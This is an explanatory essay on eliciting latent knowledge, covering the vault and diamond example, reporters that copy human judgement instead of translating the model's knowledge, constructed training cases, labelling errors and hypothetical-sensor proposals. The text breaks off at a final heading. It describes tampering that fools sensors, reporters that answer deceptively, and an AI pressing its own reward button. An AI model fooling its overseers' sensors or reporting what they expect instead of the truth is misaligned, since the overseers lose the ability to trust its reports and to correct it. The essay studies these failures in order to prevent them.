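# Whether reporters trained on human-constructed scenarios learn the constructor's model instead of the truth

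## What a reporter is, and how constructed cases are meant to train it

Eliciting latent knowledge is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. It arises when a model has worked out something about the world that its output does not show and its users cannot check. The task is to train the model, or an addition to it, to answer questions about such facts honestly. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) introduced the problem under that name in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC).

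An obvious way to train a model to answer honestly is to ask it questions whose answers people already know. When people could not find the answer by looking, they can construct a case whose answer they know, for example by staging a theft, running a simulation, or writing a story. Researchers disagree about whether a model trained on such cases learns to state the truth or whatever the makers of the cases understood.

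### The vault

Christiano and colleagues use one imaginary example throughout. A building holds a diamond, and its sensors and machinery are too complicated for a person to operate well, so an AI system operates them. The core of the system is the predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. People rate forecast videos, and another model learns to reproduce their ratings. A planner then searches through many action sequences for one whose forecast earns a high rating. People judge only the videos, so they don't need to understand the actions.

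Some action sequences leave a picture of a safe diamond on the screen without keeping the diamond safe. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives the example of a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens. A planner that selects on forecasts alone will rank this outcome as highly as a foiled robbery, even without a hostile motive. Interference that makes sensors show something other than what is happening is called tampering. More cameras would make tampering harder, and Christiano and colleagues favour adding them but do not want to depend on them. The owners would be adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system, and a capable enough planner might still defeat every camera at once.

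Their alternative starts from the predictor. Suppose a thief is about to put a convincing fake on the pedestal, and the predictor therefore correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond. The substitution presumably figures somewhere in the computation behind that forecast. Latent knowledge is information like this, which the predictor has worked out about the world but does not show in its output. The reporter is a second output, or "head", on the same network. It uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still in the room. If people reject every plan for which the reporter answers "no", tampering no longer helps a plan get accepted, and people don't need to understand how the tampering would have worked.

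### Two reporters that fit the same data

The reporter's possible failures are easiest to see in a simplified model of how the predictor and the person each think. Christiano and colleagues suppose that both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows mark how the probability of one variable depends on the values of others. The two nets contain different variables. The predictor's might have one for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point, while the person's might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country".

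One possible reporter, the direct translator, searches the predictor's points for the diamond and sets the person's variable to match, which puts what the predictor has inferred into human terms. Another, the human simulator, uses only the actions and the video, including the forecast part, and works out what a person would conclude from them. Let *z* be everything the predictor has inferred, *a* the actions and *v* the video. The direct translator computes *T*(*z*), where *T* is a translation between the two nets, and the human simulator computes *H*(*a*, *v*), where *H* is the person's own reasoning. Since *z* includes *a* and *v*, a network that reads *z* could learn either function. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a proposal for training models under varying qualities of oversight, still uses these two terms to frame the problem.

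Asked whether the diamond is in the room, the two reporters answer as follows.

| Case | What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The diamond stays on its pedestal | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Obvious tampering | A thief takes the diamond and tapes a crooked photograph over the lens | A hand, then a crooked photograph | No | No |
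| Undetectable tampering | A thief takes the diamond and alters the camera feed in a way no person would notice | The diamond | No | Yes |

The direct translator is honest but can be wrong. If a thief fools the predictor too, the direct translator will repeat the predictor's mistake.

In the most straightforward training method, a weak AI operates the vault, so that people can follow everything that happens, including a few clumsy attempts at tampering, and the reporter trains on their answers. All of this data falls in the first two rows of the table. The two reporters agree on every example, so they have the same loss (the measure of error that training reduces), and the data favours neither. Examples from the third row would separate them, but people who go by the video would label those examples "yes" and so reward the human simulator. Even one such error favours the human simulator,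 because it reproduces the labeller's mistake and the direct translator does not. Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling errors aside. They think that careful developers could eliminate them from the training set, and that the two reporters would still have the same loss.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state this as two theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They describe the world as a graph of causes and effects in which an evaluator rewards the answer it considers most probable, and they call a trained system "robustly capable" if it keeps choosing the best-rewarded behaviour however the circumstances shift. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training, and the mistakes follow a learnable pattern, every robustly capable system ends up simulating the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training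 method that doesn't favour one robustly capable system over another *may* produce one that simulates the evaluator.

The second theorem describes the situation that careful developers would hope to be in, but it depends heavily on its premise of indifference. Real training methods have an inductive bias, meaning that properties of the network and the training procedure determine which of several equally well-fitting functions the network learns. The theorem does not quantify the risk or rule out a bias that favors the right function. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which removes the need to translate between two different nets.

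### Where a known answer can come from

The developers lack correctly labeled examples for the third row of the table. To try to supply them, people construct cases, which are training examples staged, simulated or written so that the people making them know the right answer even though an observer would get it wrong. The constructor is the person or team, with any AI help, who designs the case and provides the label. The human simulator answers "yes" on such an example, but the label is "no", so training pushes the network away from human simulation. Constructed cases come in four kinds, which differ in where the label comes from.

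One way to construct a case is to have a person stage the event. Christiano and colleagues imagine a trusted operator who runs the vault's machinery by hand and tries to fool the people watching. The operator knows what happened to the diamond because they planned the trick. Everything in the case is real, including the camera. But Christiano and colleagues gave up on the strategy as a full solution because a reporter could score perfectly by learning the operator's understanding of the world instead of the observer's.

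In a simulation, the constructor can read the label directly from the state of the simulated world, so nobody has to judge it. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built one at Redwood Research from short Python programs. A list represents a vault and at first contains a "Diamond" object. A robber and a protector each execute some lines of code, and then three measurements report the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description mentions a diamond. The diamond counts as safe if a "Diamond" object is still in the list at the end. In one example, the robber removes the diamond, but a rock of equal hardness remains and altered code reports the right shine and description, so all three measurements come out positive.

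Roger and colleagues wrote the possible actions by hand, as 29 easy templates that never lead to tampering and 76 hard ones. Their training set has 5,000 trusted programs, on which the measurements are always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones, a tenth of which have measurements showing a diamond that is not there. They withheld the true labels on the untrusted programs from the methods under test, which are meant to work without them. For comparison, they also trained a model on the true labels, and it easily learned to tell whether the diamond was there. Correct labels for tampered cases are evidently effective when later cases come from the same templates, but a real predictor could encounter kinds of tampering for which nobody had written a template.

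The same benchmark includes written scenarios. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, wrote stories about an AI that has to reach a profit target by a deadline and sets out its plan. In some stories the AI plans to deceive the auditor, for instance with a forged bank website. GPT-4 then predicted what the auditor would find by checking the bank's website, phoning the bank and going through the transactions. GPT-4 also supplied the label, by answering whether the account would "actually (in truth)" contain the money. Roger and colleagues say they used GPT-4 in place of reality to save money. The stories stop before anyone carries out the plan, so there is no bank balance to check the label against. The label is only a model's opinion of how the plan would turn out, which is much further from a fact than a label taken from the contents of a Python list.

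Invented readings for a sensor that does not exist are the furthest from fact. The constructor describes an instrument that nobody installed, or that nobody could build, and writes down what it would have shown. The constructor may know the scene perfectly well, but the reading is only as good as their idea of how the instrument would behave.

In much of the current experimental work, researchers construct the model instead of the scenario. They train a language model to keep a secret, or to answer differently when some cue appears, and then test whether a given method can recover what they planted. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) reviews several such studies and objects that their models were easy targets because nobody had built them to resist the methods under test. It also cites an argument for working with censored language models, which withhold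 knowledge that no experimenter had to implant.

### The builder, the breaker and the worst case

Christiano and colleagues evaluate training strategies on paper, without experiments, in a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a strategy, such as training the reporter on questions that people can answer with confidence. The breaker describes a possible world in which the strategy could fail, such as one where the predictor's Bayes net differs from a person's. The builder says which reporter the strategy ought to produce there, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that would do equally well in training. The builder may then dispute the scenario by asking for more detail and looking for a contradiction. If the builder finds one, the breaker needs a new scenario. Otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy. A strategy must also use only a little more computation than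 training the same system without an honest reporter, because Christiano and colleagues fear that somebody will otherwise build the system without one.

The standard is severe, because a method fails if it gives clearly wrong answers for even one plausible way the predictor could work. "Plausible" does exclude some things. In an earlier essay, *My research methodology*, Christiano explains the approach and describes a story he had to withdraw, in which an AI predicted events by simulating the world at the level of atoms. The story contradicted itself because no computer could do that in detail for a world that contains the computer itself. He replaced it with a model that reasons at a level merely lower than people are used to, or in simpler but alien terms, and the difficulty for his strategy came back.

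"Clearly wrong" is defined by three conditions, which keep the breaker from winning on technicalities. First, the model must understand the question, which it does if it can predict how people would answer all kinds of hypothetical questions about the terms involved. Second, its answer must be plainly wrong about something concrete. A thief who swaps the diamond for a fake has plainly removed it, but the breaker may not use a case where someone replaces the diamond's carbon atoms one by one over many years, because it is unclear whether the result is the same diamond. Third, the model must know better. Christiano and colleagues don't formally define knowledge, but they give two working signs of it. Some feature of the model's computation tracks the fact in question, and this improves the model's predictions. A predictor that forecasts exactly how a fake diamond will look on camera, attached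 to a reporter that says the real one never left, meets all three conditions.

The usual objection is that no real neural network carries out tidy inference in a Bayes net, so we may learn little from failures in that setting. Christiano accepts the premise but replies that large networks will probably do something similar some of the time, and that he has seen no proposal that works *because* a network is messy. This is a reasonable judgement about where the burden of proof lies, but it does not address how large a predictor must be before a method fails. In a footnote to the report, Christiano and colleagues grant that messiness may change that size. As a caricature, they suggest that a method that fails on a tidy predictor with a billion parameters might keep working on a realistic one until it reaches a trillion. For anyone deciding how to train a particular system, that thousandfold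 difference could matter more than the eventual failure.

Christiano and colleagues insist on the worst case because they worry that a method which works on systems of roughly human ability could fail soon after systems pass that level, with little warning or time to find another. The Alignment Research Center has kept this attitude in its later work. Its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes an attempt to estimate a model's behaviour from its weights, on the principle that one should never assume that unseen behaviour resembles the behaviour already seen.

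A counterexample in this game shows that a failure is possible, but not how likely it is. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, in which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered rewards of up to $50,000 for new strategies, states that the failures it has in mind "may or may not come up in practice". In the same announcement, ARC says it suspects that better data will never be enough, and that a solution will have to look at the structure of the model as well as its answers. That is a reason to doubt that constructed cases can guarantee an honest reporter, though the game can't be used to determine whether they would produce one most of the time.

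## The argument that constructed cases teach the constructor's model

Christiano and colleagues make the argument about staged events, in which the vault's human operator tries to fool the observers and then labels the events in their place. If the argument holds for staged events, it should hold at least as well for simulations and stories, where the constructor controls more of each case.

### What the operator knows

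The operator has an advantage over the observers even if they are all equally clever. Suppose the vault's camera has 100 software weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator starts from an effect they want, such as a frozen picture, and looks for a way to get it. They think of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and build a plan around number 9. An observer studies the video and the list of actions, thinks of weaknesses 12, 90 and 17, finds no sign of any of them, and concludes that the diamond is safe. The observer would have understood weakness 9 but didn't happen to think of it.

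Training on the operator's labels penalises a reporter that copies the observer. *Stable Pointers to Value II*, an essay on giving AI systems goals about their environment, also considers training on deliberate fakes. These would serve as negative examples, so that a classifier learns to notice when an agent plays a video of bridge-building in front of its own camera.

Christiano and colleagues assume for simplicity that everyone understands the same things. In practice, a locksmith might stage and label one trick, and a programmer another. To fit all the labels, a reporter would need the combined understanding of everyone who staged a case.

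### A reporter that checks all 100 weaknesses

The observer could follow the trick if the operator explained it afterwards, so nothing in the label goes beyond what people understand. This suggests a different bad reporter, a strong human simulator, which makes the best inferences that human understanding allows, including ones the observer might miss. It looks for signs of all 100 weaknesses, finds number 9, and answers "no".

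Christiano gives a definition that fits this reporter in another essay, *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches*. Let *s* be a possible state of the world as people conceive it, and let *O*(*s*) be what a person would observe in that state. Given a question *q* and an observation *ω*, the idealised human answer is

HumanAnswer(*q*, *ω*) = Answer(*q*, *P*(*s* | *O*(*s*) = *ω*)).

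The reporter computes it by taking every state that people can conceive of, keeping the ones that would have produced the observation, weighting them by probability, and deriving the answer from them. For the vault, the observation is the actions and the video.

Suppose, for example, that operators exploit weakness 9 in one case out of 1,000. Doing so requires an odd command that otherwise appears in only one case out of 10 million. When the command appears, the odds that someone is exploiting weakness 9 are about 10,000 to 1. An observer who never considers weakness 9 will still dismiss the command as noise.

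No computer could do this calculation exactly for a model of the world as rich as a person's. Christiano and colleagues therefore settle for a reporter that makes the best inferences it can, and they argue that these inferences are good enough to fit the training data.

The table below applies the argument to 10,000 training cases, again with invented counts. In 9,000 cases, the video shows everything there is to discover. In each of the other 1,000, the operator picks one of the 100 weaknesses at random. The observer checks three of the 100 at random, so it catches about 30 of the 1,000 tricks and misses about 970.

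| Kind of case | Number in training | Copy of the observer | Strong human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 9,000 | 0 errors | 0 errors | 0 errors |
| The operator exploits one of the 100 weaknesses | 1,000 | 970 errors | 0 errors | 0 errors |
| The attack depends on transistor physics that no one understands | 0 | Wrong in later use | Wrong in later use | Right in later use |
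| All training cases | 10,000 | 970 errors | 0 errors | 0 errors |

Training on the operator's labels penalizes the copy of the observer, which gets nearly a tenth of the training cases wrong. But the labels don't distinguish the strong human simulator from the direct translator.

The zeros depend on the assumption that the predictor detects every trick. If it misses 20 of the 1,000 tricks, the direct translator repeats those 20 errors. Christiano and colleagues argue that the strong human simulator errs only in those same cases. If the predictor correctly forecasts that a hacked camera will show nothing wrong, it must have identified the weakness the operator used. People understand that weakness too, so a reporter that makes the best inferences it can in human terms should also find it. The simulator therefore makes at most 20 errors, and the direct translator still has no advantage.

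The direct translator and the strong human simulator give different answers in the third row of the table. Christiano and colleagues imagine that the AI running the vault knows a fact about transistors that lets it corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look innocent to a person. The predictor has learned the effect, so the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone. The strong human simulator checks for all 100 weaknesses that people know of, rules them out, and answers that the diamond is safe. It may well be more confident than an observer who checked only three. Teaching the constructors more physics would lengthen the list, but the simulator would still fail on any weakness missing from it.

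The strong human simulator is harder to dismiss than most other functions that fit the training examples. Any finite set of examples fits endlessly many functions, but most are absurd and we don't usually worry about them. Christiano and colleagues agree that some can be ignored. For example, they expect ordinary methods of discouraging needless complexity to eliminate a reporter that answers correctly unless the year is 2022, when it says "banana". The simulator, however, follows a single procedure throughout and gets the training answers right for a good reason. A predictor that has to forecast what people do may also already contain much of the model of human reasoning that the simulator needs.

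### Secrets that the predictor doesn't know either

A constructor might try to defeat the strong human simulator with a case whose answer the constructor knows but nobody else could infer. Such cases are easy to produce with encryption. For example, an operator could write a message, encrypt it, and show the result to the camera. An equally able observer would need an exponentially long time to recover the message, and so would a reporter that reasons as people do.

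The predictor can't decode the message either, because it has only the same actions and video as everyone else and the code is just as hard for it to break. The direct translator can report only what the predictor has inferred, so both reporters fail to match the operator's label. The same is true of anything that happens entirely out of view, such as an operator tossing a coin to decide which pocket to hide the diamond in.

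To separate the reporters, the constructor needs a case where they know the answer, the predictor has also computed it, and a reporter would need a great deal of computation to work it out again in human terms. Christiano and colleagues can't rule out a clever dataset of such cases, and leave the possibility to further research. Such a dataset would help only if training also penalised reporters for the amount of computation they use. In practice, they would include inputs that are as hard as possible for a bad reporter but easy for anyone who knows what really happened. They have no good method for producing these inputs, and would rely on highly skilled people to invent them case by case.

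This also exposes a gap in the argument that the simulator errs only where the predictor does. Even if a predictor can recognise a trick in its own terms, a reporter may be unable to recognise it in human terms with the computation available. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge subtleties here. Their assumption seems reasonable for software weaknesses that a person could check one at a time, but less secure for tricks that combine many steps, where the number of possibilities grows quickly.

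### What would the operator say?

A network could also fit the labels by predicting the answers of whoever supplied them, without reasoning about the vault in human terms. Christiano's *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021) describes this possibility for a model that is given video of recent events and answers questions about what will happen next, such as whether someone will blackmail a woman named Alice. The "intended model" is a direct translator. The "instrumental model" uses its knowledge of the world to predict which answer would appear in the training set, so it can predict the blackmail and still answer that none will happen.

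Christiano notes that most attempts to fix this by adding carefully labeled examples, in which blackmail or deception misleads the person answering, have the same flaw. The model can learn whatever process actually produced the training data, and "you can't generate datapoints where that process goes wrong." This extends the vault argument to any constructor, including a large team with recordings, computer logs and AI assistance.

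Christiano's own proposal uses two labelling processes. In the simple one, a person at the scene answers the question. In the complex one, investigators go through camera footage, testimony from many people and traces from computer programs, with help from other AI systems, before making their best judgement. They collect some cases in which the simple process gets the answer wrong and the complex process catches the mistake, perhaps a tenth as many as there are ordinary cases, and some of these can be hypothetical. These cases rule out a model of the simple process, just as the operator's labels rule out a copy of the observer, but a model of the complex process still fits all the cases. Christiano tries to deal with that model by changing which answers count as simple during training, under assumptions he calls "somewhat-heroic". *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human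 answers*, a follow-up written after work with Christiano, identifies many problems with the proposal and ways to patch some of them.

It is less clear how a model of the operator would handle the transistor attack, because no operator could have planned it. Christiano and colleagues suggest in a footnote that a person who somehow carried out the attack would probably have stumbled on the right actions by chance. That person would be as surprised as any observer and would say that the diamond was safe. A network that predicts the operator's answer by modeling such a person would give the same answer.

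But this is a strange explanation for the network to settle on. If the attack depended on 200 yes-or-no choices all being right, the chance of getting them all right by accident would be about 6 in 10^61. Christiano and colleagues concede that an accident isn't the most likely explanation, but they think a network could easily generalise this way because it would never have seen anything so improbable in training. They add that the best explanation might be worse. For instance, someone might have assassinated the operator, leaving a more intelligent AI to make the decisions. A model of "whoever supplies the labels" might then give whatever answer that AI would give.

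These are guesses about how a network would extend a rule to a situation the rule never covered, and the network might do something else. The argument requires only that there be a reasonable way to extend the rule other than answering honestly.

### Two claims about constructed data

The claim that reporters learn "only what their trainers understood" has a strong and a weaker reading. The strong reading is that constructed data can contain only what its makers understand. The weaker reading is that, in such data, the truth matches the best inference from the makers' understanding, so training on the data does not favor either one.

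The strong claim is false of staged events. When an operator corrupts the memory of a real camera, the attack may also warm a chip, delay a frame by a few milliseconds or leave an entry in a log file. These effects occur whether or not anyone understands them, and a predictor trained on the recordings can learn from any that affect what the camera shows. The claim is closer to true of a written story, where a forged bank website has only the properties the writer gave it. Simulations fall in between, because their makers write the rules but may not foresee all their consequences.

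The weaker claim still holds, because it is about answers to questions. The operator's label records only that the diamond is gone. The recording may contain the delayed frame, and the direct translator may even benefit from it, but the strong human simulator reaches the same answer without it. Since training compares the reporter's answer with the label, both reporters have the same loss.

The conclusion depends only on the weaker claim, so pointing out that staged events are real does not refute it. Even if the strong claim is completely wrong and every recording is full of physics that nobody understands, training can't distinguish the two reporters as long as both answer every labelled question correctly. But suppose the recordings contain only familiar physics, and in one case the label is right, the predictor's model includes the reason, and the best available inference in human terms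 gives the wrong answer. That case would favour the direct translator even though its makers understood everything in it.

The weaker claim can fail, however, when an event doesn't go as its constructor expected. For example, an operator might try to steal the diamond by remote control, but an unknown electrical effect jams the mechanism and the diamond stays where it is. The operator has already disabled the camera, so it shows nothing. If the operator labels the case from their plan, they will say that the diamond is gone, and the strong human simulator will make the same mistake. If someone opens the vault and looks, they will find the diamond and correct the label. If the predictor modelled the jam, the corrected label favours the direct translator. Inspection matters because it allows the label to be corrected when the constructor's understanding is wrong.

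Even where the weaker claim holds, it shows only that the two reporters do equally well in training, not that training will produce the constructor's model. Astral Codex Ten says that an AI trained on flawless answers will choose between truth and belief "for inscrutable AI reasons, or just flip a coin." Christiano and colleagues also see some use in constructed cases. If they had to build such a system at short notice, they would combine deliberately tricky inputs with methods for improving human understanding, which they think might have a good chance of catching many bad reporters. A prediction that the reporter will learn the constructor's model needs a further reason, such as an inductive bias towards that model or mistakes in the labels.

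### How labelling errors favour the simulator

Eliezer Yudkowsky described the effect of mistaken labels before the Alignment Research Center's report, in the Arbital article *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*. In his example, developers want an AI to put a strawberry on a pedestal. To teach it what a strawberry is, User1 places objects in front of its webcam, and User2 presses a button whenever they see what looks like a strawberry on the pedestal. Each button press ends a causal chain that runs from the strawberry farm to the strawberry, then to User2's perception of it, and finally to User2's hand.

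The developers want the AI to learn the concept of a strawberry, but a concept from further along the causal chain that produces the labels, such as the button being pressed, will fit them at least as well. Suppose that User2 slips on a banana peel and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry. This label comes from the slip, not from any fact about strawberries. An AI that has learned to predict button presses might later put a convincing plastic strawberry on the pedestal, or build a small robot to press the button. Giving a third person an override button would only add one more person for the AI to model and manipulate. Experiments wouldn't help either, because whenever the AI pressed the button itself, it would find that the object counted as a strawberry.

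Yudkowsky concludes that, for a sufficiently intelligent system, the best classifier of the labels "will always pass through User2". The banana peel example makes this sound more certain than it is. One mislabelled scarf among thousands of examples is noise, and a training method that discourages needless complexity is unlikely to learn a rule about banana peels. The danger comes from mistakes that follow a pattern, such as User2 accepting every realistic fake. Yudkowsky seems to recognise this, since he suggests testing the problem in a toy model whose labellers "sometimes make mistakes in a regular way".

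He also thinks the difficulty might be manageable. For instance, a learning algorithm could keep everything it learns about User2 separate from its concept of a strawberry. But he worries that a capable system would get around this restriction by relying on properties of the object so complicated that they amount to a hidden model of User2.

Christiano's 2021 post adds that, if developers keep collecting data and sometimes make mistakes, the instrumental model will eventually win however strongly the inductive bias favours honesty. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that training begins with a preference for the direct translator worth *B* bits, and that each patterned mistake in the labels costs it *c* bits relative to the simulator. With *n* examples and an error rate of *ε*, the direct translator stays ahead only while

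*n* × *ε* × *c* < *B*.

If *B* is 50 and *c* is 10, the simulator stays behind only if the training set contains fewer than five mistakes. That means an error rate below 1 in 2,000 for 10,000 examples, and below 1 in 200 million for a billion examples. If *B* is zero, the inductive bias favours neither reporter, and a single patterned mistake puts the simulator ahead.

Christiano and colleagues treat mistaken labels as a secondary problem because they think training can tolerate some error, an amount they call a "margin of error". A training method that favoured honesty when the labels were perfect would also work with a few mistakes. Yudkowsky's article puts more weight on the mistakes. Christiano and colleagues see this as a disagreement about which part of the same problem to work on first.

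Not all mistakes count against the direct translator. In Christiano's post, a person glances around a room and counts the chairs but misses one hidden behind something. Investigators who later study the video miss it too. If the model also doesn't know the chair is there, an honest answer will agree with the wrong label. Christiano therefore aims for labels with no errors the model can identify. This is more realistic than aiming for perfect labels, but the standard rises as models improve. A more capable predictor might infer the chair from a shadow, and a label that used to be harmless would then reward the simulator.

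Staged events avoid the most common mistakes because the operator knows about the trick that fools everyone else. But they introduce a different kind of mistake when the plan fails and the operator doesn't notice. Written scenarios, such as the stories about a deceived auditor, are even more prone to this second kind.

### Keeping errors within the margin

Christiano and colleagues say that developers who want to collect a billion examples without a mistake need an error rate of around one in a billion. At exactly that rate, the chance of having no mistakes is only about 37%. If 10,000 examples are enough, they say, any rate well below 1 in 10,000 will do. They write that confidence at the one-in-a-billion level "does not seem extraordinary", at least with an AI pointing out ways the person might be wrong. They give no measurements to support this, and that level of accuracy is a great deal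 to ask of human judgement.

Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to make the target easier to reach. One is a less strict loss. If training rewards a reporter for matching a person's answer exactly, even the choice of words favours the simulator. A commenter discussing *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, another of Christiano's essays, points out that many wordings can be correct, and that predicting which one a person would choose takes a fairly good understanding of how they think. Christiano and colleagues would instead compare the reporter's answer with a second, generated answer. The loss is 1 if the reporter's answer is unambiguously worse, and 0 otherwise. An honest answer is then penalised only when a person is confident of something false.

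Penalizing a reporter only for unambiguously wrong answers works poorly when the answers are probabilities. If a reporter gives a 10% chance that the diamond will stay in the room, and it does stay, the reporter was not unambiguously wrong and so escapes the penalty. The proposed solution is to have the predictor settle on one specific account of what happened and have the reporter answer questions about that account. The person can then judge a definite answer instead of a percentage.

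Another remedy is to train an AI critic to tell people how their judgement might be mistaken. People will then often decline to judge a case, which is acceptable as long as enough confident judgements remain. Christiano and colleagues expect such criticism to be fairly easy for a system that can already predict both what will happen and what people will think. But a sufficiently sophisticated critic might be able to make people doubt anything, and the researchers rely on techniques such as debate between AI systems to prevent this manipulation.

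A similar difficulty came up in the discussion of *ARC's first technical report*, the post that announced the work. To expose tampering, Ramana Kumar proposed training a model to suggest experiments whose results would contradict what people expected. Mark Xu, who co-wrote the report, replied that an AI with a much better understanding of the world could find a surprising experiment after any action, including a good one. It might predict, for example, that a mixture of 1,000 chemicals would produce self-replicating proteins, when people expected nothing to happen. Limiting the experiments to ones that people understand would avoid this, but some tampering would then go undetected. The same trade-off applies to an AI critic, because caveats that people can't assess might cast doubt on everything, while limiting the critic to caveats they can assess might miss the mistakes that matter.

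Developers could also try to reduce the number of examples the reporter needs. The easiest way is to let the reporter share parameters with the predictor, but the predictor already contains a model of people, so sharing might make the simulator easier to learn. Christiano and colleagues also warn that the hardest cases may require a lot of data, because an honest reporter could be very complex.

Their last suggestion is to look for mistakes after the data has been collected. If a few examples decide which reporter the network learns, those examples should have an unusually large influence on its answers where the two reporters disagree. Developers could estimate this influence from the gradient of the loss, which measures how each example pushes the network's parameters, and then discard the outliers or relabel them more carefully. Discarding outliers would be risky for constructed cases.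 A staged theft that fools every observer is rare and surprising, as a labelling mistake is, so a correct label that exposed the simulator would stand out too. Relabelling such a case would preserve it, provided that the second labeller had checked the vault.

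## The proposal to train on hypothetical sensors, and the objections to it

A staged theft can train a reporter only on tricks that somebody is able to perform. John Maxwell proposed a kind of constructed case that might avoid this limit, and the Alignment Research Center awarded him $2,000 for it. Developers would ask the model what some other instrument would have shown if it had been in the vault, instead of asking whether the diamond is safe. They could judge the readings themselves or, if the hypothetical instrument were advanced enough, get the answer directly from it.

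### From a movable camera to a diamond detector

Maxwell begins with ordinary supervised learning, in which a model learns to map inputs to known outputs. For the vault, the inputs are the AI's actions and whatever other data people have about the scene, and the output is the reading of one fixed camera. Maxwell adds six inputs: the camera's latitude, longitude and height, and the three angles of its orientation. To collect training data, developers choose these six values at random, mount the camera to match, run the vault as usual and record the picture. After enough repetitions, the model should be able to predict the view from a spot where no camera has been.

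All readings at this stage come from a real camera, so nobody has to invent anything. The benefit is that a plan must now look right from every angle people might ask about. A photograph taped over one lens would fool that camera, but the forecast view from the opposite wall would show the photograph and the empty pedestal.

The next step is to vary the type of sensor, which a seventh input could specify as a camera, a microphone or a touch sensor. Maxwell then replaces that input with a sentence describing what the sensor measures and what form its output takes, which should work best if the model already understands language. Developers could then ask the model to predict readings from instruments they don't have, such as a detector of microscopic robots. The most extreme example is a "diamond presence sensor", which reports the probability, according to the vault AI's latent knowledge,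 that the diamond is there. Nobody could build one, but a model that predicted its readings correctly would be a direct translator.

Maxwell saw this, and wondered whether he had only moved the problem. He hoped that a model would more naturally learn whether statements match the world than whether people would endorse them on reflection. But he doubted that this was enough, because the model might learn people's *mistaken* idea of what it means for a statement to match the world. He tentatively suggested training first on data that contains no people or other agents, so that the model acquires a concept of truth before it encounters anyone's beliefs. That might help, but developers would still need labelled examples to connect the concept to sentences about diamonds.

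### Sensors that would change a person's mind

The vault's owners couldn't look through the readings of every sensor they can describe, so Maxwell would train a model to predict the verdict a person would reach from any given set of readings. Suppose the model predicts "protected" when the person sees only the camera footage, but "stolen" when they also see the reading from a pressure plate under the pedestal. The plate is then a pivotal sensor, one whose reading would change the person's verdict.

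The model could find pivotal sensors by trying one description after another, or by learning to generate promising ones. Some sensors would work only in combination. For example, two touch sensors might weigh the robber on the way in and out, and the difference might equal the diamond's weight. Maxwell would also vary how long the person studies the readings and how many hours they have been taught about the vault. If the predicted verdict changes after an extra hour, something may be wrong with the plan.

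A wider search also produces more false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one harmless sensor in 10,000 would give a reading that wrongly convinces a person the diamond is gone. A search through 100,000 sensors would find about ten of these for every plan, good or bad. If one alarming reading is enough to reject a plan, the owners would reject almost every plan. Maxwell expected that some sensors would change verdicts for bad reasons, and suggested searching only basic types such as cameras and microphones. But that excludes exotic instruments, which are the most likely to reveal an attack that cameras and microphones miss.

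### Three ways to answer for a sensor that isn't there

Suppose developers describe a hypothetical detector on the vault's ceiling that lights up whenever the real diamond is in the room. The AI's plan removes the diamond and releases a program that finds every electronic device in the vault and makes it report a diamond. The developers ask what the detector would show.

One reasonable answer is the true value, which is dark because the diamond is gone. But if someone had really mounted a detector on that ceiling, the program would have found it too, and it would be lit. A model could also predict what the person who writes the record would expect the detector to show. Someone who understands the program would expect it to be dark, while someone who doesn't would see a diamond on the camera and expect it to be lit.

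These are three different functions of the same case, and each is a sensible way to understand the request. The table shows how they fare on different kinds of training record. "Writer's expectation" means what the writer would expect the record to contain, given their understanding of the case, without checking.

| Training record | Recorded reading | True value | Device open to tampering | Writer's expectation |
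|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed camera, no theft | Diamond | Diamond | Diamond | Diamond |
| Installed camera, and the program hides a theft | Diamond | No diamond | Diamond | Diamond |
| Invented detector; the thief stages the same theft and writes the record | No diamond | No diamond | Diamond | No diamond |
| Invented detector; the theft fails unnoticed and the thief writes the record from the plan | No diamond | Diamond | Diamond | No diamond |
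| Invented detector; the theft fails and someone opens the vault before writing the record | Diamond | Diamond | Diamond | No diamond |
| Later use; an attack on every device that nobody understands | None | No diamond | Diamond | Diamond |

A model trained on real sensors is supposed to predict what they record, even when the recording is false. When the program corrupts an installed camera so that it shows a diamond, training rewards the model for predicting that image. After training on thousands of installed sensors, the model has therefore had plenty of practice at predicting what devices show after tampering, but none at predicting what they should have shown. If it treats the ceiling detector the same way, it will answer that the detector is lit.

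Invented readings for a staged theft have the opposite effect. The thief knows that the diamond is gone and records the detector as dark, which penalises a model whose answers assume the device was hacked. But the thief's expectation fits this record as well as the true value does, just as the strong human simulator fitted the operator's labels.

A model trained on both kinds of record could learn two rules, one for installed sensors and another for imaginary ones. A single rule, predicting what the writer would put in the file, covers both, because someone who copies out the recording of a hacked camera expects to find a diamond in it. Needing only one rule might make the writer's expectation easier to learn, but needing a model of the writer could make it harder, and the data give no way to tell which effect is stronger.

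The record that someone makes after opening the vault counts against the writer's expectation, because the reading comes from what they found, not what they planned. Of the three functions, only the true value fits both this record and the staged theft. A fourth function, which predicts what an inspector would find, could also fit everything, but it fails if a later attack leaves a fake good enough to fool the inspector too.

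### Can a description say what it means?

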